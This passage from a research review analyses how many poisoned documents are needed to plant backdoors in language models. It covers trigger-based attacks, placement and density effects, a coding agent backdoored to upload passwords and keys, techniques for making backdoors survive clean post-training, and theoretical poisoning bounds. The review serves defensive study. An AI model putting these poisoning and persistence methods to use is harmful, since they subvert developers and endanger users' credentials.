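Hu and colleagues provide the clearest size comparison in pretraining. In their main runs, agents with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters all trained on the same corpus, in which 0.1% of the documents, or roughly half a million, were poisoned. With the file-path trigger, the per-prompt success rate was 13.1% for the smallest agent, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest.

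Results varied widely between seeds. The middle model's three runs ranged from 24% to 84%, and its worst run was below the smallest model's best. All three runs of the largest model had higher rates than every run of the other models, though, so the overall trend is probably real. This doesn't show that larger models learn the backdoor from fewer examples, because Hu and colleagues measured these rates after several stages of clean post-training. They guess that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through those stages.

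Their results also show that 250 documents are not always enough. For a trigger made of rare characters, they lowered the budget in the 4-billion-parameter model from 0.1% to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. The attack then worked on only 1.4% of prompts, against 20.0% at the full rate, although the poison contained about as many tokens as in the gibberish study. The wording of the poison also had a large effect. At 0.1%, documents that stated the file-path rule in ordinary prose gave the 92.7% success rate, while documents that imitated a chat gave 3.2%.

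Fine-tuning studies report still other thresholds. *SilentCall* (2026) reports that a backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) gives a minimum of about 500 for a different behaviour. The number of poisoned examples an attack needs can stay stable as the corpus grows and still differ between attacks.

Poisoning without a trigger may not have such a threshold. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes models of up to 1.3 billion parameters whose pretraining data contained planted public comments favouring one entity over another. The comments made the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, prefer the favoured entity more often, by 3.0 percentage points at a poison rate of 0.001%, 9.5 points at 0.01% and 18.6 points at 0.1%. This effect grows gradually with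 the amount of poison, whereas the gibberish backdoor is absent at 100 documents and strong at 250. Before fine-tuning, the effect at a given rate was roughly the same across model sizes. After fine-tuning, the larger models kept less of it, which is the reverse of the pattern in the agents.

Halder and colleagues measured general damage rather than a backdoor, and found that larger models were more sensitive to a given poison rate at a comparable stage of training. An attacker who wants to degrade a model in general is competing with all the clean text, so a rate is probably the more natural budget for that attack.

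The largest model in any published pretraining study of backdoors still appears to be the 13-billion-parameter one from 2025. Hu and colleagues stopped at 4 billion parameters because of cost, and expect the vulnerability to be at least as severe in production models. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the near-constant count of poisoned samples will hold as models grow, or whether it applies to more complex behaviours such as writing insecure code.

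Going from 260 billion tokens to 10 trillion is a 38-fold increase. If the count kept growing at the fastest pace consistent with the 72 models, an exponent of 0.3, an attacker who needed 250 documents at 13 billion parameters would need about 750. Under the rate hypothesis, the attacker would need about 9,600. The estimate of 750 assumes that the trend continues smoothly, and it might not. The flat curve is good evidence about the 22-fold range it covers, but weaker evidence about the next 38-fold increase. Carlini and Terzis, for example, found that their attack with 75 poisoned pictures weakened in the largest training sets.

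## Experiments that vary poisoned and clean data separately

The pretraining runs could not separate the effect of dilution by clean text from the effect of larger models learning faster. Researchers can separate the two by training the same model with the same recipe on every combination of several poisoned-example counts and several training set sizes. This table gives the poison rate for each combination.

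| Poisoned examples | 1,000 examples in total | 10,000 in total | 100,000 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 500 | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 5,000 | not possible | 50% | 5% |

If success depends on the rate, the three 5% cells on the diagonal should have the same attack success rate. If it depends on the count, the cells in each row should match.

### Resuming a pretraining run

Running a full grid in pretraining would be very expensive, so Souly and colleagues approximated one with Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints (saved copies) from throughout training. They restarted the 6.9-billion-parameter model from its checkpoint at 71,000 of 143,000 batches and continued the original training with poison mixed in. They used the backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German.

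For the main comparison, they trained for 300 steps at poison rates from 0.1% to 5% (the paper's methods section gives the run length as 100 steps). Because all runs were equally long, they plotted the attack success rate during training against the number of poisoned samples processed so far, instead of comparing the finished models. With 1,024 sequences in a batch, a run at 5% reaches 300 poisoned sequences after about 6 steps, while a run at 0.1% needs about 290 steps and processes roughly 50 times as much clean data. At equal numbers of poisoned samples, the success rates were similar whatever the poison rate.

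The extra clean data was still tiny next to the 71,000 batches the model had already been trained on. The experiment therefore tests whether clean text between poisoned samples weakens them, but not whether the total amount of clean text matters. To test the effect of the total, the team took checkpoints after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each on ten fully poisoned batches at the same learning rate. The attack reached a high success rate on every checkpoint after four poisoned batches, which were 0.011% of all the training data for the earliest checkpoint and 0.003% for the latest. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, and the poisoned batches came one after another, whereas an attacker's web pages would normally be scattered through the corpus.

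### A hundredfold range in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can test many combinations of poisoned and clean data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger of three Latin words. They varied the number of poisoned examples and increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, training for one epoch and repeating each setting five times. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined the attack's success rate, and the hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. The models continued to refuse harmful requests without the trigger.

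For every poisoned example, the team added one harmful question without the trigger, answered with a refusal. A dataset of 1,000 examples with 100 poisoned ones therefore contained 100 of these refusals and 800 ordinary instructions. Because the number of refusals matched the number of poisoned examples, the hundredfold increase in clean data consisted almost entirely of ordinary instructions unrelated to the backdoor.

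In a second grid, the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface. They planted the German backdoor, and the clean examples were English questions and answers of the same kind as the poisoned ones. They trained for one pass over sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest set and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. If success had depended on the poison rate, the largest set would have needed 5,000 to 9,000 poisoned examples.

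These results limit how fast N* can grow. In the least favourable case, the threshold was 50 examples in the smallest set and 90 in the largest, which makes the exponent α in n^α about 0.13. The pretraining runs allowed values up to 0.3, but that figure combined the effects of dilution and model size. Some of the GPT-3.5 results rest on few runs, though. Most settings had two runs, those near the threshold had two or three, and most settings at 100,000 examples had only one because of the cost. Souly and colleagues also note that their clean questions were much less varied than pretraining text.

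*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025), a preprint from the company hydrox.ai, uses a similar grid over a narrower range, with 5 to 250 poisoned examples in fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000. Each poisoned example paired a harmful request and a one-word trigger with the single-word answer "Sure". In Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, the share of triggered requests that got an unsafe answer rose steeply until about 50 poisoned examples, then levelled off at around 80%, whatever the size of the training set. The similar threshold in the two models is some evidence that larger models do not need fewer examples to learn this backdoor, although the plotted results vary a lot between runs.

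GPT-3.5 also learned to answer "Sure" after about 50 examples, in sets of 1,000 and 2,500, but it then stopped without giving any harmful content. N* for that model is therefore about 50 if success means saying "Sure", but no number they tested, up to 400, was enough to produce an unsafe answer.

### The fitted formulas

Souly and colleagues went on to summarise their results in formulas. They used symbolic regression, in which a program searches through many possible equations for a simple one that fits the data. For Llama, with N poisoned examples in a training set of n, the result was

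ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^N).

The exponent is minus 0.86 raised to the power N. With no poison it equals −1, and the predicted success rate is 0.86/n, which is almost zero. Each additional poisoned example shrinks the exponent by 14%. As it approaches zero, n^0 = 1 and the success rate levels off at 86%. (The two 0.86s are separate fitted numbers that happen to agree.) Solving for N gives

N = ln[ln n / ln(0.86/ASR)] / 0.151,

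where 0.151 is −ln 0.86. For a success rate of 80%, ln(0.86/0.80) is 0.0723. With n = 1,000, ln n is 6.91, so N = ln(95.5)/0.151, or about 30. The same calculation for the other sizes gives:

| Training examples | Poisoned examples for 80% success | Poison rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 32 | 0.32% |
| 100,000 | 34 | 0.034% |

Multiplying the training set by 100 adds between three and four poisoned examples to the formula's result. Because n enters only through ln(ln n), the increase is the same for any target success rate. The formula is much more sensitive to the target. For a set of 1,000 examples, it gives 17 poisoned examples for 50% success, 30 for 80% and 42 for 85%, and it does not allow success rates above 86%. That ceiling is too low, because Souly and colleagues report that a Llama model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of triggered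 requests.

The formula for the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 is

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^N).

For 80% success, the GPT-3.5 formula gives about 32 poisoned examples at n = 1,000 and 37 at n = 100,000, well below the 50 to 90 in the experiments. This is probably because the paper prints the base to one digit, and any value from 0.85 to 0.95 would round to 0.9. A base of 0.94 would give 54 and 63 examples, in line with the data, while 0.85 would give about 20 and 24. The published formula is therefore too imprecise to predict a threshold for GPT-3.5, although the predicted number grows slowly with n at any base in that range. The Llama formula has two digits, so rounding changes its answer by only one or two examples.

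For the Pythia checkpoints, the fitted formula contains no n at all:

ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^N).

N almost certainly counts fully poisoned batches, since the checkpoints reached high success rates after four of those, or about 4,100 samples. If N counted poisoned samples, four of them would produce a 90% success rate, which is implausible in batches of 1,024.

Souly and colleagues call these equations trends, not laws. They warn that many functions look alike over the range they tested, and that adding or removing data points, or allowing the program different mathematical operations, could produce a different equation. Their search rules also required a formula containing both n and N, so the presence of n in the Llama and GPT-3.5 formulas is not evidence of dilution on its own. The formulas summarize the results over the tested range, but the grids are better evidence that the number of poisoned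 samples needed is nearly constant.

### Poisoned and benign data in similar amounts

In those grids, poison was usually a small part of the data. *SilentCall* covers cases where it is a large part, using a backdoor in an agent that uses software tools. It fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 benign ones. Each run made two passes through the data and counted as having installed the backdoor if at least 90% of triggered requests set it off.

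No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even in the smallest sets, where that much poison made up 49% of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Two runs succeeded with poison rates between 15% and 25%, so poisoning could succeed in a larger set at a much lower rate than one that failed in a small set.

*SilentCall* also groups the runs by poison rate to show that the rate is a poor guide:

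| Poison rate | Runs that installed the backdoor |
|---|---|
| 0–15% | 0 of 18 |
| 15–25% | 2 of 29 |
| 25–35% | 22 of 48 |
| 35–45% | 6 of 17 |
| 45–55% | 12 of 25 |
| 55–65% | 17 of 20 |
| 65–100% | 4 of 4 |

The paper emphasises that success falls between the third and fourth rows. This is a weak argument, because 22 of 48 and 6 of 17 could easily differ by chance, and success otherwise mostly rises with the rate. Either hypothesis would predict that rise, since the runs with the highest rates also tended to have the most poison. The failures below 750 are more convincing and rule out a single critical rate. However, the benign data varied only fourfold, so this experiment is a much weaker test of slow dilution than the GPT-3.5 grid.

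The threshold is also not sharp. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates of 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. Two of them missed the 90% standard despite having more than twice the minimum amount of poison. Their final training losses were within 0.007 of each other, so a developer would not have noticed from the loss which models had learned the backdoor. *SilentCall* gives no installation probability for individual settings, because two successes in four runs are compatible with a true probability from 7% to 93%.

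Clean data had a clearer effect on whether the backdoor appeared only with its trigger. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the benign ones, 31 of the 36 models with the backdoor misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When the poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. *SilentCall* concludes that only a narrow range of poison amounts works for an attacker, from enough to install the backdoor up to the amount of benign data.

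The same results support another explanation. This table groups the 63 models that learned the backdoor by how many benign examples they had trained on.

| Benign examples | Models with the backdoor | Of these, still conditional | Median misfire rate without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
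| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

Of the 35 models trained on at least 1,988 benign examples, 34 stayed conditional, compared with 4 of the 28 trained on fewer. This threshold separates the models better than whether poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones. It was chosen after seeing the results, but it suggests that the model may need a certain number of benign examples rather than a certain ratio. Distinguishing the two would require increasing the poisoned examples well beyond 3,181 while keeping the benign examples at 3,181.

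Tan and colleagues saw a similar effect in GPT-3.5. With a fixed number of poisoned examples, the share of unsafe answers to requests without the trigger fell from about 15% in training sets of 1,000 examples to nearly zero in sets of 2,500. In both experiments, clean data made the backdoor harder to notice. Poisoned web text used for pretraining will always be mixed with far more clean data, so having too little clean data is a problem for attackers mainly in small fine-tuning sets.

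### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Clean data can even be necessary for a backdoor to form. In *Homeopathic Learning*, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German words, for a user named Michael. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered Michael in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy answered him in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English. The added lists lowered the poison rate from 100% to under 5% without changing the number of poisoned samples.

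The longer training that came with adding clean data does not explain the result. Training on the poison alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and training on 20 times as many poisoned lists with no clean data produced German in at most 4% of answers. The proposed explanation is that in the poisoned data the name always occurs with the task of continuing a number sequence, so nothing ties the German to the name specifically. The clean lists show the same task without the name or the German, which leaves the name as the distinguishing feature. If so, the clean data must resemble the poison, and the German answers did disappear when the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions.

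The GPT-3.5 and Llama grids are consistent with this, because their smallest training sets already held hundreds of clean examples, including questions of the same kind as the poisoned ones but without the trigger. The finding that the required number of poisoned samples stays flat applies to adding clean data beyond that point. Experiments that start with only poisoned data can give a different result.

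*Homeopathic Learning* also found that at very low poison rates, once there was on average less than one poisoned example per batch, further clean data weakened the backdoor again. The Llama grid showed no such dilution, even though training on 100,000 examples in batches of 32 takes about 3,100 batches, so 34 poisoned examples would appear in only about one batch in 90. The German lists may be an unusually weak poison, since no single example shows the behaviour the model is supposed to learn.

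### Constant in clean data, not across attacks

The thresholds differ far more between these attacks than they did with the amount of clean data within the Llama or GPT-3.5 grid. The table shows approximate values. The gibberish row comes from the 72-model pretraining experiment, in which model size increased with corpus size.

| Source | Backdoor | Model | Training data | Poisoned examples needed |
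|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Complies with harmful requests | Llama, 8 billion parameters | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 30 to 34 (from the formula) |
| Tan and colleagues | Answers "Sure" to harmful requests | Llama, 1 and 8 billion | 1,000 to 10,000 examples | about 50 |
| Souly and colleagues | Switches to German | GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 |
| Souly and colleagues | Produces gibberish | 600 million to 13 billion | 6 to 260 billion tokens | 100 to 250 |
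| *Homeopathic Learning* | Answers one user in German | Qwen3, 8 billion | 100,000 clean examples | about 500 |
| *SilentCall* | Misuses a software tool | Qwen3, 4 billion | 795 to 3,181 benign examples | 750 to over 1,000 |
| Souly and colleagues | Switches to German | Pythia, 6.9 billion | 35,000 to 142,000 batches | about 4,100, in pure batches |

The rows differ in too many ways to attribute the gaps to any one cause. The threshold for success is 80% in some rows and 90% in another. *SilentCall* trained on its examples twice and *Homeopathic Learning* ten times, while the Llama, GPT-3.5 and pretraining experiments made one pass, so counting every exposure to a poisoned sample would widen the gap between the top and bottom of the table. The fully poisoned batches inflate the Pythia figure, because packing more poison into a batch raises the number of poisoned samples needed.

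A few comparisons are cleaner:

- **Same backdoor, different model and recipe.** GPT-3.5 needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues could not find out why, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning works. They mention the learning rate, the fine-tuning method and the size of the model as possible reasons.
- **Same model, different poison.** When Tan and colleagues attached the trigger to harmless requests and removed all harmful ones from the training data, the number needed for a reliable "Sure" rose from about 50 to about 150. Even then, the smaller Llama model gave unsafe answers to only about 20% of triggered harmful requests.

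The constant count therefore applies to a given backdoor, model and training recipe as the clean data grows. A developer can use N* measured on a small dataset as a rough estimate for a larger one, provided the recipe stays the same and the small dataset contains clean examples resembling the poison. The high threshold in *SilentCall*, whose backdoor must issue a specific tool command, suggests that more complex behaviours take more poison, but the German number lists needed about 500 examples for a much simpler behaviour.

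## How order, density, learning rate and later clean training change the count

Several parts of the training recipe have a far larger effect than the volume of clean data on how many poisoned examples an attack needs. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to switch to German, varying the learning rate alone changed that number by a factor of 4.5.

### Learning rate

A higher learning rate makes each update move the model's parameters further, so each poisoned example has more effect. Souly and colleagues varied the learning rate multiplier in OpenAI's fine-tuning interface from 1 to 16, using training sets of 1,000 examples and testing poison counts in steps of ten. Raising the attack success rate above 80% took 20 poisoned examples with a multiplier of 16 and 90 with a multiplier of 1. The poison rate needed therefore rose from 2% to 9% with the same amount of data, so a poison count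 or rate is incomplete without the learning rate.

If the relationship between those endpoints is a smooth power law, the number of poisoned samples needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the learning rate, so quadrupling the learning rate roughly halves the number. Llama fine-tuned on 10,000 examples also needed more poisoned samples at lower learning rates.

The effect was harder to see in the Pythia checkpoints. When the team gave each checkpoint its learning rate from the original pretraining run, about four fully poisoned batches were still enough, though the results were noisier at the early checkpoint, where the learning rate was higher. But the team counted poison in whole batches of 1,024 samples, so a moderate change in the number needed would be easy to miss.

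### Poison density

In another set of Pythia runs, the team varied the density of poisoned samples within poisoned batches (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often those batches appeared (every batch, every second batch or every fifth). At a given density, the attack needed about the same number of poisoned samples however many clean batches came in between, but it needed more at higher densities.

Souly and colleagues hypothesize that the model has to make a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. Each batch produces one update, so about 1,000 poisoned samples are spread over ten updates at a density of 10%, but only two at 50%. If only the number of updates mattered, the 50% batches would need five times as many poisoned samples as the 10% batches, and if only the number of samples mattered, they would need the same number. The results fell between these predictions, with denser batches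 needing slightly fewer updates but more samples.

The hypothesis remains untested. The team did not vary the batch size while keeping the poison the same, which would test it directly. The number of updates would not be the same budget for every model either. Pythia learned to switch to German in about four updates on fully poisoned batches, while GPT-3.5, trained one example at a time, took 50 to 90.

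Souly and colleagues expect density to matter little in realistic attacks. It had an effect only when a batch held many poisoned samples, and a few hundred poisoned documents scattered through a pretraining corpus will rarely share a batch. If the hypothesis is right, scattering is also the most efficient arrangement for the attacker, because nearly every poisoned document gets its own update.

### Poison at the start, at the end or throughout

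For the Llama backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, Souly and colleagues trained on the same data with the poison mixed evenly through the run, all at the start, or all at the end. When they put the poison at the start or end, they moved the harmful questions answered with refusals along with it, so the rest of the run contained only ordinary instructions. They compared the arrangements with 1,000 and 10,000 examples in total.

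Mixing the poisoned examples evenly through the training data worked best. Putting them at the end was about as effective if there were at least 100 of them, and putting them at the start was mostly ineffective.

However, the team reports the opposite order for 20 poisoned examples, which were enough at the start of training but not at the end. This seems to conflict with the caption of the matching chart, which describes early poisoning as mostly ineffective. Both statements could be true if the 20 early examples left a weak backdoor that still worked better than the one left by 20 late examples.

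Because the examples were identical, the ordinary instructions must have made the model harder to poison before the late examples arrived. The runs with 1,000 examples support this, because late poison needed fewer examples when less clean data came before it. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but suggest that the clean fine-tuning somehow moved the weights to a point where the backdoor is harder to learn. So the volume of clean data did affect the count here, but only because all of it came before the poison. The Pythia checkpoints showed no such effect, even though the latest had four times as much clean pretraining as the earliest.

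The effect of the poison's position also depends on the learning rate. When the team steadily lowered the rate during the Llama run, as developers often do, poison placed at the end of training became ineffective because the last updates were so small. Evenly mixed poison worked about as well as before.

An attacker who plants web pages usually cannot choose where they fall in the training order. Zhang et al. and Hu et al. both assume random positions, the arrangement that worked best in Llama. Poisoning a single source of fine-tuning data may work less well if the developer trains on that source early and on clean sources afterwards.

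### Clean training after the poison

Souly and colleagues trained the Pythia checkpoint from batch 142,000 on five fully poisoned batches, then continued the original run on clean data for its last 995 batches. The attack success rate fell roughly logarithmically, dropping about as much between the 10th and 100th clean batches as between the 100th and the last. The backdoor was still partly effective at the end.

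The same clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, phrases resembling the trigger sometimes caused the model to switch to German, but this mostly stopped within the clean batches that followed. The backdoor became less reliable for the attacker but also harder for a developer to find by accident.

How fast a backdoor decays during clean training depends on how the attacker planted it. Souly and colleagues took three mixtures of density and frequency that had all reached a success rate of nearly 100%, continued training on clean data, and found that each decayed differently. One mixture's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. With only three mixtures, they draw no conclusion about which kind lasts. But the number of poisoned samples needed to install a backdoor is not always enough to keep it working until the end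 of training.

When Llama saw the poisoned examples first, fine-tuning it on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate to near zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples it had seen. (The paper gives this as 32,000 steps, but at its stated batch size of 32 it would be about 3,100.) When the team mixed the poison evenly among the same number of clean examples, the number of poisoned examples needed barely changed. Mixing probably keeps renewing the backdoor, because even a few dozen poisoned examples recur often enough that the model never trains on clean data alone for long.

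Clean data aimed at the backdoor's behaviour works much faster. Souly and colleagues built what they call a simulated alignment set from German questions with English answers and no trigger. Training on it teaches the model to avoid the German replies that the backdoor produces, much as safety training teaches a chatbot to refuse harmful requests.

In two GPT-3.5 models, one poisoned with 90 and the other with 180 of 10,000 examples, 50 to 100 corrective examples sharply reduced the attack success rate. With at least 100, the rate was below 30% but not zero. In Pythia, 2,000 corrective examples brought it to nearly zero, whether or not the model had first been fine-tuned on 52,000 ordinary instructions.

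A hundred corrective examples therefore had much of the effect that 100,000 ordinary examples had in Llama, although the models and backdoors were different. Souly and colleagues caution that the GPT-3.5 backdoor may have been unusually easy to remove. OpenAI's fine-tuning interface probably adjusts only a small set of weights, so the backdoor may have been confined to those.

### Survival through post-training

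Commercial chatbots go through more training than simulations of this process include. After fine-tuning on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), they are trained on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better (preference training). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot on these pairs directly. Another method uses the pairs to train a separate reward model, which scores the chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning. Agents often go through a further round of reinforcement learning with rewards for completing tasks.

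In Zhang and colleagues' pretraining runs, the gibberish backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but the jailbreak did not. This may be because the harmful requests in the jailbreak poison came from a public dataset of human preferences, and the safety training used the preferred answers from the same dataset. The model therefore trained on similar requests with the opposite answer, while nothing in post-training targeted gibberish. Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation, that their briefly pretrained models were too weak to learn a behaviour as complex as the jailbreak.

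They also contrast the failed jailbreak with *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues found that safety training did not remove their backdoors. According to Souly and colleagues, those backdoors lasted best in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad, and supervised fine-tuning was the most effective way to remove them. However, Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. Their result shows that a strongly learned backdoor can survive safety training, but not that a few hundred web documents could produce one.

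Work from 2026 follows backdoors through later stages of training. Hu and colleagues poisoned pretraining data and then trained their agents with clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who gives a developer a model that already has a backdoor. When a certain comment appears in the code the agent is reading, the agent uploads a file of passwords and keys. The developer, unaware of the backdoor, trains the model on clean software-engineering tasks. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, after each stage.

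| Model and backdoor | Before post-training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters, file-path trigger | low | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, rare-character trigger | low | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 |
| Zhan and colleagues, 3 billion | 100 | 8 | not used | 7 |
| Zhan and colleagues, 7 billion | 100 | 20 | not used | 20 |
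| Zhan and colleagues, 30 billion | 100 | 7 | not used | 8 |

Hu and colleagues allowed 32 attempts per prompt and Zhan and colleagues allowed one, so their success rates are not comparable, but the patterns across training stages are. Nearly all the change came during supervised fine-tuning. That stage made the backdoor visible in Hu and colleagues' agents, because a freshly pretrained model does not yet know the chat format used in the test prompts, but it removed most of the backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' models. Reinforcement learning had little effect in either case. Zhan and colleagues did see success rise from 6% to 12% in the largest model when they put the trigger as early as possible in the task, but each figure is based on 100 prompts, so the difference could easily be chance.

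Zhan and colleagues explain the losses with a first-order approximation. Let L be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model strongly associates the trigger with the malicious command. One clean update with learning rate η changes it to

L after ≈ L before − η × (g_backdoor · g_clean),

where the two g's are the gradients of the backdoor loss and of the clean training loss. If the gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative and the clean update weakens the backdoor. If they are compatible, clean training leaves it alone or even strengthens it. A backdoor should therefore last longer if it starts with a lower loss or has a gradient more compatible with the clean data. When the team varied each factor and held the other roughly fixed, both went with better survival. They then refined the 7-billion-parameter model to improve both before handing it over. Its success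 rate after supervised fine-tuning was 74%, compared with 20% without the refinement, and it did equally well on ordinary tasks at the end.

An outside attacker who only plants documents cannot tune a model in this way, but the first factor still matters for poisoning budgets. The attack success rate cannot rise above 100%, while the loss can keep falling. Poisoned samples beyond the number needed to install a backdoor may therefore make it more durable, and measuring the budget right after poisoning would not show this.

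The poison budget needed for a backdoor to survive post-training can be large. Hu and colleagues' rare-character trigger had almost stopped working by the end of post-training at the two lowest poison rates they tried. It worked on 0.8% of prompts at a poison rate of 0.01%, slightly less often than at 0.0005%, a difference the team attributes to noise because each rate had a single run. Like Zhang and colleagues, they used only one corpus size, so neither study shows whether survival depends on the number of poisoned samples or the poison rate. Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 pretrained models through post-training, so the near-constant count applies to installing a backdoor and may or may not extend to keeping one.

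A backdoor can also leave something behind after it appears to be gone. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned models on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. When they changed 90 of the refusals (2%) into harmful answers with a trigger phrase, the attack success rate was above 90%. Clean preference training afterwards, with either DPO or a reward model, reduced the rate to near zero in every model they tested.

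They then poisoned the preference data as well. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, reaching 100% success by poisoning only the preference data took 2% of the pairs. If the model had already trained on about 22 poisoned refusals, 1% of the pairs was enough. Poisoning 180 refusals and leaving the preference data clean achieved nothing. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that preference training deactivates the earlier backdoor without erasing it. They add the poisoned share of the refusals to the poisoned share of the preference pairs to get one budget of 1.5%, but these are shares of different datasets, so the total does not give a number of examples.

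With the reward-model method, neither dose of poison worked alone, but the two together worked in the larger models. Adding a clean round of DPO between the two poisoned stages largely stopped the combination from working.

The backdoors that vanished in these studies mostly made a model do things its later training taught it not to do, such as answering harmful requests or replying in German. Nothing in the clean data contradicted the backdoors that lasted, which produced gibberish or the file-path command. This comparison is loose, because the models and doses differed, and long training on ordinary instructions also removed Llama's backdoor. The pattern would still explain why a developer gains almost nothing by mixing 100,000 unrelated examples in with the poison, and much more by training on them afterwards or by adding a few hundred that contradict the backdoor's behavior.

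## What mathematical theory says about counts and fractions

The experiments show that unrelated clean data gives a model little protection, but not why. Most of the mathematical theory suggests the opposite. It defines the attacker's budget as a fraction of the training set, so the number of poisoned examples a model can withstand grows in proportion to its data.

### Where the fraction comes from

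Statisticians who study corrupted data often use a contamination model. A share r of the examples comes from a source the attacker controls and the rest from a clean one, so the model learns from the mixture

(1 − r) × clean data + r × poison.

This expression does not include the size of the training set. That suits quantities to which every example contributes, such as an average. If an attacker replaces 100 of 10,000 measurements that lie between 0 and 1, the average moves by at most 0.01. Replacing 100 of a million moves it by at most 0.0001, and moving it by 0.01 would take at least 10,000 replacements.

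Learning theorists use a harsher version called malicious noise, in which an adversary gets to replace each training example with probability η. A short argument shows how large η can be before every learner fails. Suppose two candidate rules agree everywhere except on a group of inputs that makes up a share ε of the clean data. The adversary puts all their examples in that group, with the labels the wrong rule would give. Clean examples in the group then make up (1 − η)ε of the training data, and poisoned ones make up η. The two are equal when

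η = ε / (1 + ε).

At the threshold, the data look the same whichever rule is true, and a learner can only guess. For ε = 1%, the threshold is 0.99%, which is 99 examples in a training set of 10,000 and 9,900 in a million.

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) also bounds the damage an attacker can do by corrupting a given fraction of the data. But a backdoor changes behaviour on inputs that the clean data may not contain. If the two rules disagree only on triggered inputs, ε and the threshold are both close to zero. The argument then gives no guarantee against a backdoor at any poison rate.

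### Guarantees stated as a number of examples

Levine and Feizi's defence, Deep Partition Aggregation, has a guarantee expressed as a number of poisoned examples. The developer splits the training set into many separate subsets, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) builds on this method.

Suppose a developer splits 50,000 images into 100 subsets of 500 and trains a classifier on each. For one photograph, 70 classifiers vote "cat" and 30 vote "dog". Each poisoned image is in only one subset, so it can change at most one vote. This requires assigning each image to a subset based only on the image itself, since otherwise inserting one image could move others to different subsets. If an attacker changes 19 votes from "cat" to "dog", "cat" still wins 51 to 49, but changing 20 produces a tie. The developer can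 therefore guarantee the answer against any 19 poisoned images without knowing what they look like. The guarantee applies to each input separately, so it also covers a photograph with a trigger on it, provided the vote on that photograph is lopsided enough.

Whether the guarantee of 19 images grows with the training set depends on how the developer splits the data. If the developer splits 5 million images into 100 larger subsets and the votes divide in the same proportion, the guarantee is still 19 images. With 10,000 subsets of 500, a vote of 7,000 to 3,000 withstands 1,999 poisoned images. The guarantee then grows in proportion to the training set, staying at about 0.04% of it.

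Protecting a language model this way against 250 poisoned documents takes at least 501 models, even if they vote unanimously. Splitting a corpus of 260 billion tokens that many ways leaves each model about 520 million tokens, less than a twentieth of what the smallest model in the gibberish experiment trained on.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Let d be the smallest number of clean examples from which the best available learner can classify a given input reliably. Wang and colleagues conjecture that, with a training set of n examples, no defence can tolerate more than n/d poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. The conjecture assumes an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can remove examples as well as add them.

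Intuitively, a learner needs about d examples to learn the task. If n/d of the n examples are poisoned, a random draw of d will contain one poisoned example on average, so the learner cannot rely on getting d clean examples.

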